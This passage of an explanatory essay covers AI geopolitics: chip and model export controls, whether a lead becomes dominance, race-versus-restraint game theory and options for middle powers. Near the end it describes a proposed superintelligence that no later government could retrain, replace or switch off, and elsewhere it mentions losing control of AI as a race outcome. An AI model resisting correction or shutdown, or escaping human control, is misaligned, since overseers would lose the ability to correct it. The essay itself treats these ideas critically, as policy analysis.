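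American controls on encryption, which makes messages unreadable without a secret key, failed much sooner. In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally had to limit the software they exported to 40-bit keys. Only about a trillion such keys are possible, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995, a French student did so in eight days using spare machines. Foreign programmers could write stronger encryption themselves, and supporters of the American program PGP exported its code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

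AI models are more like encryption software than chips, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that anyone can copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Once foreign users have a good substitute, withholding the American model costs sales and denies them little. A chip factory needs rare machines, specialised suppliers and years of practice, so controls on equipment have a better chance of lasting as COCOM did.

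### The case for controls and the case against

Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is the one part of AI where the United States is clearly ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations judges China to be equal or ahead in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity. If that is right, selling chips gives up the only advantage that a government can easily withhold. Supporters can also cite Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Li Qiang, China's premier, who have both named the chip controls as the biggest constraint on Chinese AI, according to another Council on Foreign Relations analysis.

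On this view, weak enforcement explains why Chinese models have stayed close. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes, and stopping Chinese developers from training on the answers of American models, might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", far longer than the four to seven months of recent estimates. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in the policy. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every three months, the leader's models could complete tasks 16 times as long as its rivals' could with a 12-month lead, and 256 times as long with a 24-month lead (this calculation is not Anthropic's).

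Critics can point to what Chinese developers have achieved under the controls. In July 2026, after nearly four years of chip controls, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Anyone could download its weights, and no government could recall the copies. British and American government testers had the model attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed American models succeeded six or seven times.

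Supporters of the controls can cite the same tests. Across 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20. No one knows how Kimi K3 would have done if Moonshot had been able to buy as many chips as it wanted. The results are consistent with the controls having delayed Chinese developers without stopping them, but also with a lag that has little to do with chips.

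Supporters and critics differ most over selling finished chips. If Beijing would favour domestic chips whatever Washington did, refusing to sell costs the United States revenue but widens the gap between the two countries by depriving China of computing power. If the refusal drives Chinese firms to domestic suppliers, it widens the gap now and may narrow it later. In both cases, how soon China can supply itself depends on its access to chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to sell more H200s without giving up its lead would therefore have more reason to keep the equipment controls.

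## Whether a lead becomes power over other states

A country with a hundred times its rival's income could outspend it on almost anything, but the rival would not have to obey. Sytsma leaves open whether an economic gap would become a strategic one. For that to happen, the leading country would need to be able to act against other states in a way they could neither prevent nor punish.

### The claim that the best AI decides everything

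Some people who expect a lead in AI to compound think it would almost automatically give the leader power over other states. They argue that access to AI capabilities will outweigh every other influence on world politics, which would make a world with fast AI progress easier to forecast than most. They expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI automates research, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. They also expect the superpowers to foresee this, so that each backs a race to superintelligence with state money and state security.

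On this view, a race without an international agreement ends in one of three ways. One country wins and dominates the others. Or people lose control of the AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war. Such an attack is likely if AI research is predictable or visible enough for the follower to see that waiting will weaken its position.

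The country losing the race could start such a war with the weapons it has today, which weakens the claim that only AI matters. The premise that the advantage can only grow also depends on progress continuing until AI can automate research. If progress levels off before then, even people who think only AI matters accept that no single factor would decide the outcome. Better models do not yet speed up research nearly enough for a lead to widen on its own, according to the calculation adapted earlier from Cunningham and colleagues.

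A lead can keep growing forever and still stay small. In an invented example, a lead that starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, with the growth halving each year, never reaches 20 points. The argument holds only if the lead becomes large enough to defeat an opponent, and how large that is depends on the opponent's defences.

### Nuclear weapons and slow procurement

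Several states can already destroy a much richer enemy's cities. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a decisive strategic advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. They doubt this is possible, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Suppose that a follower could launch 300 warheads and that the leader could stop each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 would be about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead it would be 74 percent, which still leaves a one in four chance that at least one gets through. (This example is not Patell and Guest's.)

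Superintelligence might improve those odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The follower has the easier task, since it only needs some of its weapons to survive. An income a hundred times the follower's is therefore weak evidence that the leader could disarm it.

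But nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its prosperity. A government could hardly threaten nuclear war because another country's economy was growing faster, or because foreign firms had taken its customers. Deterrence might therefore stop a leading state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage but not a decisive economic one.

Turning new technology into military power also takes time. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Suppose that the income gap grows at 0.25 a year, as in earlier examples, and that military equipment reflects the economy of five years before. When the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, its forces would reflect a lead of less than four to one. (This calculation comes from neither Sytsma nor Rendall and colleagues.) The gap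 still reaches the armed forces eventually, but other states have a few years to see the economic gap before they face its military consequences.

Before a lead becomes power over other states, rivals could still attack what it depends on. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as inputs that an adversary might try to degrade, and mention that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. A country doesn't need good AI to attack these inputs. The leader could protect its data centres, but it would have to do so before its lead had made it safe from retaliation.

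### How the expectation of divergence changes behaviour now

A lead can cause conflict long before it exists, if other states expect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower in a dispute with the leader could get 40 percent of what it wants today, by bargaining or by war, but that the damage from war would offset 15 points of that, leaving 25. If the follower expects to get only 5 percent once the leader's AI has matured, it does better to fight now than to wait. The leader could avoid the war by promising at least 25 percent later if the follower believed it, but the leader would by then be strong enough to break the promise. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell for the general result, which holds even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and intentions.

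In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that states miscalculate because they are uncertain about each other, and that the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives. She cites the early nuclear era, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals could follow it through published evaluations and other observable signs, such as how much compute each side uses. AGI might even help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

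Under the argument for a winner-takes-all race, visibility has the opposite effect, because a follower that can see it is losing has a reason to strike. Openness should calm a government that fears worse if the lead is a few months and isn't lengthening, but it confirms the fear if the lead is compounding. The lags measured in 2026 are closer to the first case, though they exclude unreleased models. Kreps also accepts that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

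Fear of losing also affects how carefully companies develop AI. In the same volume, Miles Brundage notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage attributes part of the change to competition and part to more mature safety procedures.

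In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could persuade China to start racing. The belief that a small lead becomes permanent would then have caused the race, whether or not it is true.

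### When restraint becomes rational

Game theory can show how large the prize or the danger must be before states prefer to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two identical countries that each choose a baseline or accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

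The table gives one country's expected payoff when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3 (these values are not in the RAND report).

| Cost of catastrophe | Country's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps to the baseline | Payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| *c* = 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| *c* = 20 | Baseline | 60 | 24 |
| *c* = 20 | Accelerate | 56 | 40 |

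When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 50 although they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, a country that expects restraint from its rival prefers restraint too, though it still accelerates if it expects the rival to. Mutual restraint becomes stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

which is 16 in this example. The right side is what a country gains by accelerating alone.

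The result depends heavily on *B*, the payoff for coming second. If AGI spread so well that the second country received 80, restraint would be stable for any *c* above 4. If the second country received nothing, *c* would have to exceed 20. The expectation of divergence therefore makes a race more likely. So would a plan to withhold AGI from the loser, since it lowers *B* for whichever country comes second. (Abraham and colleagues do not discuss blockades in this way.)

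Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, because each can punish the other for accelerating. Suppose that either side would answer an acceleration by accelerating for good, and that AI earns the same in the meantime at either pace. Abraham and colleagues' condition then reduces to

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where 1 − *p* is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. In the example with *c* at 10, restraint holds as long as that chance is below 62.5 percent. (Both the simplification and the figure are this reference's own.)

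A round is in effect the time a country needs to discover that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Cheating benefits a country only if AGI arrives before the rival finds out, so good monitoring supports restraint by shortening the round. An intelligence explosion weakens restraint because it makes AGI, or a further decisive advance, more likely to arrive within any given number of months.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading country and a follower, each of which either races to superintelligence or pauses. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each country by *C*. A country that wins after racing causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, set at 15 percent, while one that wins after pausing never does.

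A state prefers to pause, given that its rival is pausing, if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))*q* − 1.

If its rival is racing, it prefers to pause only if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and *σ* measures how uncertain the race's outcome is. The table applies these conditions to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.1. The thresholds are calculated from the formulas and are not in the paper.

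| Leader's chance of winning if both follow the same policy | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

At parity, a mutual pause can hold only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply that the race could end in war or a loss of control.

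A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less so. A mutual pause is stable only if the follower puts *C* at 1.6 or more when the two are level, but at 3.6 or more when it has only a 12 percent chance of winning. Racing would raise that chance considerably and add little danger, because the follower's haste causes a catastrophe only if it wins. Divergence could therefore leave a cautious leader facing a reckless follower. A smaller prize makes restraint easier, and if *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold at parity falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

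A pause in this model is weaker than a moratorium. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins and the resulting superintelligence is perfectly safe, so they give up only speed. A real ban would also delay the benefits, and a real pause might reduce the danger without removing it. Roussel and colleagues also describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so *σ* in practice measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

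They argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would do serious harm, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes created since 2023. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because a government worried enough about AI to set up an institute may still value victory more than it fears catastrophe.

The models differ most on whether a state reduces the danger by holding back alone. In Abraham and colleagues' game it doesn't, because one accelerating country does the full harm to both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also assumes that one state's waiting does not change the likelihood of catastrophe, and concludes that the severity of the catastrophe does not affect a state's decision to deploy AGI. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how carefully the winner behaved, so a leader that is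 likely to win can make the world safer by pausing alone. This holds only if the race ends with the first superintelligence. They acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own, in which case the leader's care would not have removed the risk.

Sabotage makes restraint harder still. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players whose payoff is economic growth. Both grow faster if they cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each gains from sabotage whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Destabilising new weapons, the possibility of preemptive strikes and repeated play all strengthen the incentive to compete. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint. Root finds that cooperation to stop the spread of dangerous AI could become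 possible once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment. The three papers agree that restraint requires states to fear something other than losing to each other.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The follower in the bargaining example fights because it cannot trust the leader's promises. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such promises believable. They focus on a promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to threaten their survival, even if American AI would make this easy. The promise is meant to keep other countries from starting a preventive war against the United States. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

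The simplest measure is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. But embarrassment may not deter a government that could gain world domination, and an aggressive government could keep its commitment until it was strong enough to break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which works only if they still have something the leader needs.

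Intentions can also change. A rival might believe the current president but distrust the next one, or suspect that anyone who came close to absolute power would want to use it. Patell and Guest consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for any future government to violate other countries' sovereignty. These include writing respect for that sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and building hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. They think that if a decisive advantage were certain, making the promise to respect sovereignty credible would take a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

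The task is easier because a rival cannot be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one or that it would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, given the ones before. It then sees a 12.5 percent chance of being trampled. Reassurance that lowered its estimate of American hostility from 50 to 20 percent would reduce the total to 5 percent, which might be too low to justify a war. (The numbers are not Patell and Guest's.)

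A leader's export controls could undo some of that reassurance, because they make the leader look more likely to gain the advantage. If the controls raised the rival's estimate of that chance from 50 to 80 percent, the total would rise again from 5 to 8 percent. A self-reinforcing lead also makes a promise harder to rely on, because while the gap is widening the promise has to hold indefinitely, rather than only for the few years a rival might otherwise expect to need to catch up.

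The promise rules out only military and political domination. The leading state could keep it while its economy outgrew everyone else's. Whether that would satisfy other countries depends partly on whether they expect to share in the growth.

### Countries outside the two leading blocs

The two-bloc model leaves out middle powers such as Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, which have much less AI of their own than the two leaders. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the best models and that Europe has only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They warn that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic decline.

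One response for a middle power is to ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy known as the Vassal's Wager. Middle powers have often done this in conflicts, but it is riskier in a race to superintelligence. The patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, the ally would have no defence if the patron later violated its sovereignty. The wager looks better if the race does not end in total domination, because an ally that still has something to offer can keep bargaining afterwards.

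Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with a superpower as one of four approaches. A country could also specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, share control of AI with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. These approaches are meant to give a country more influence over how it uses AI, on the assumption that some dependence is unavoidable.

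A more ambitious plan, in Forethought's newsletter, relies on the fact that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, allies would help only in return for equal commercial access to the best AI and comparable access for their armed forces. To strengthen their position, they could host data centres for American AI companies, invest in those companies and build up factories and robots that make AI more valuable. They would also need a credible alternative, and could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused them access.

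Davidson's figures for world output suggest how much the allies' choice could matter, though Davidson does not make this comparison. The European Union, Japan and Britain together produce about 22 percent. If they sided with the United States, that group would have about 47 percent against China's 20. If they sided with China, that group would have about 42 percent against 25 for the United States. Neither group would have the majority needed to outgrow the rest of the world, so other countries would matter as well. But the allies' combined output exaggerates their power if each of them negotiates alone. If Germany lost access to American AI, for example, Japan would have little reason to give up its own.

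American allies' most useful asset is probably equipment that no one else can make, such as ASML's machines, but it gives them more power over the next generation of chips than over those already running. Their bargaining power also declines as the United States pulls ahead, so Forethought's plan is for them to press for guarantees early. One idea is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to AI. The threat would have the same credibility problem as other plans for mutual sabotage, and the United States would first have to agree to the arrangement.

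If the allies lose their economic power, they would need some other protection. The plan proposes superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. The United States might accept this because it would give up little and could still grow rich and defend itself. But the guarantee would hold only if no later government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine. The plan itself calls that degree of irrevocable control "insane", at least on the pessimistic view. Other countries would also have to check who would win a struggle between the AI and its own government, which is much harder to verify than how a model was trained.

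Stronger middle powers would not necessarily make the world safer. They could press the superpowers to slow down, and they would keep a political failure in one country from affecting every country. But they might also join the AI race, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

### When the leader withholds chips or models

The leader's restrictions can also affect its allies, as the licence requirement for two Anthropic models did in June 2026. A cut in chip supplies would take effect more slowly, because existing data centres would keep running.

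Sytsma's production equation gives a rough idea of what a country would lose if all its AI stopped working. The table assumes that its ordinary capital and the quality of its other technology stay the same. (The calculation is not Sytsma's.)

| Share of the country's work done by AI | Immediate fall in output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 80% |

The more a country has gained from foreign AI, the more it would lose if its access were cut off. Forethought's plan recommends wide adoption partly because AI companies would be reluctant to lose such large customers. That reluctance protects the country from being cut off by the companies, but their government may care less about the revenue. A country whose output would fall by 38 percent without foreign AI is in a poor position to threaten a supplier that would lose a few customers.

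The table shows the worst case, because a country with its own data centres could switch to open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A middle power that kept enough chips at home would therefore lose access to only the newest AI. For this purpose, having computing power matters more than building the world's best model. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ally might have to rely on China continuing to publish them.

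Clancy and Naugle propose measuring this kind of independence as the share of the AI computing power and frontier models a country uses that it also controls. A country that rents 90% of its computing power abroad would score 0.1 on computing power, however much AI it used. They compare such a country to an air force that flies from borrowed airfields. Open-weight models are hard to score this way, because a country can keep using a foreign model without being able to build the next one.

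Poorer countries would lose less if they were suddenly cut off from AI, since it does less of their work, but they also have less to bargain with. Segal wonders whether even middle powers, let alone developing economies, can realistically become independent in AI. Poorer countries could still benefit, depending on who keeps the gains. In the optimistic case in Forethought's newsletter, much of the value goes to whoever supplies the factories, expertise and physical labour that AI needs.

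Developing countries have plenty of physical labour, but fewer factories and specialists. If robots stay expensive, better AI could raise the value of these countries' workers. If robots become cheap, as Davidson's argument assumes, they could replace those workers' labour, the main thing they have to sell. Countries with minerals or energy might still do well, but that would depend on a few resources and who controls them. Whether or not robots become cheap, the poorest countries could fall far behind without anyone blockading them, as most countries below Benhabib and Spiegel's schooling threshold did between 1960 and 1995.
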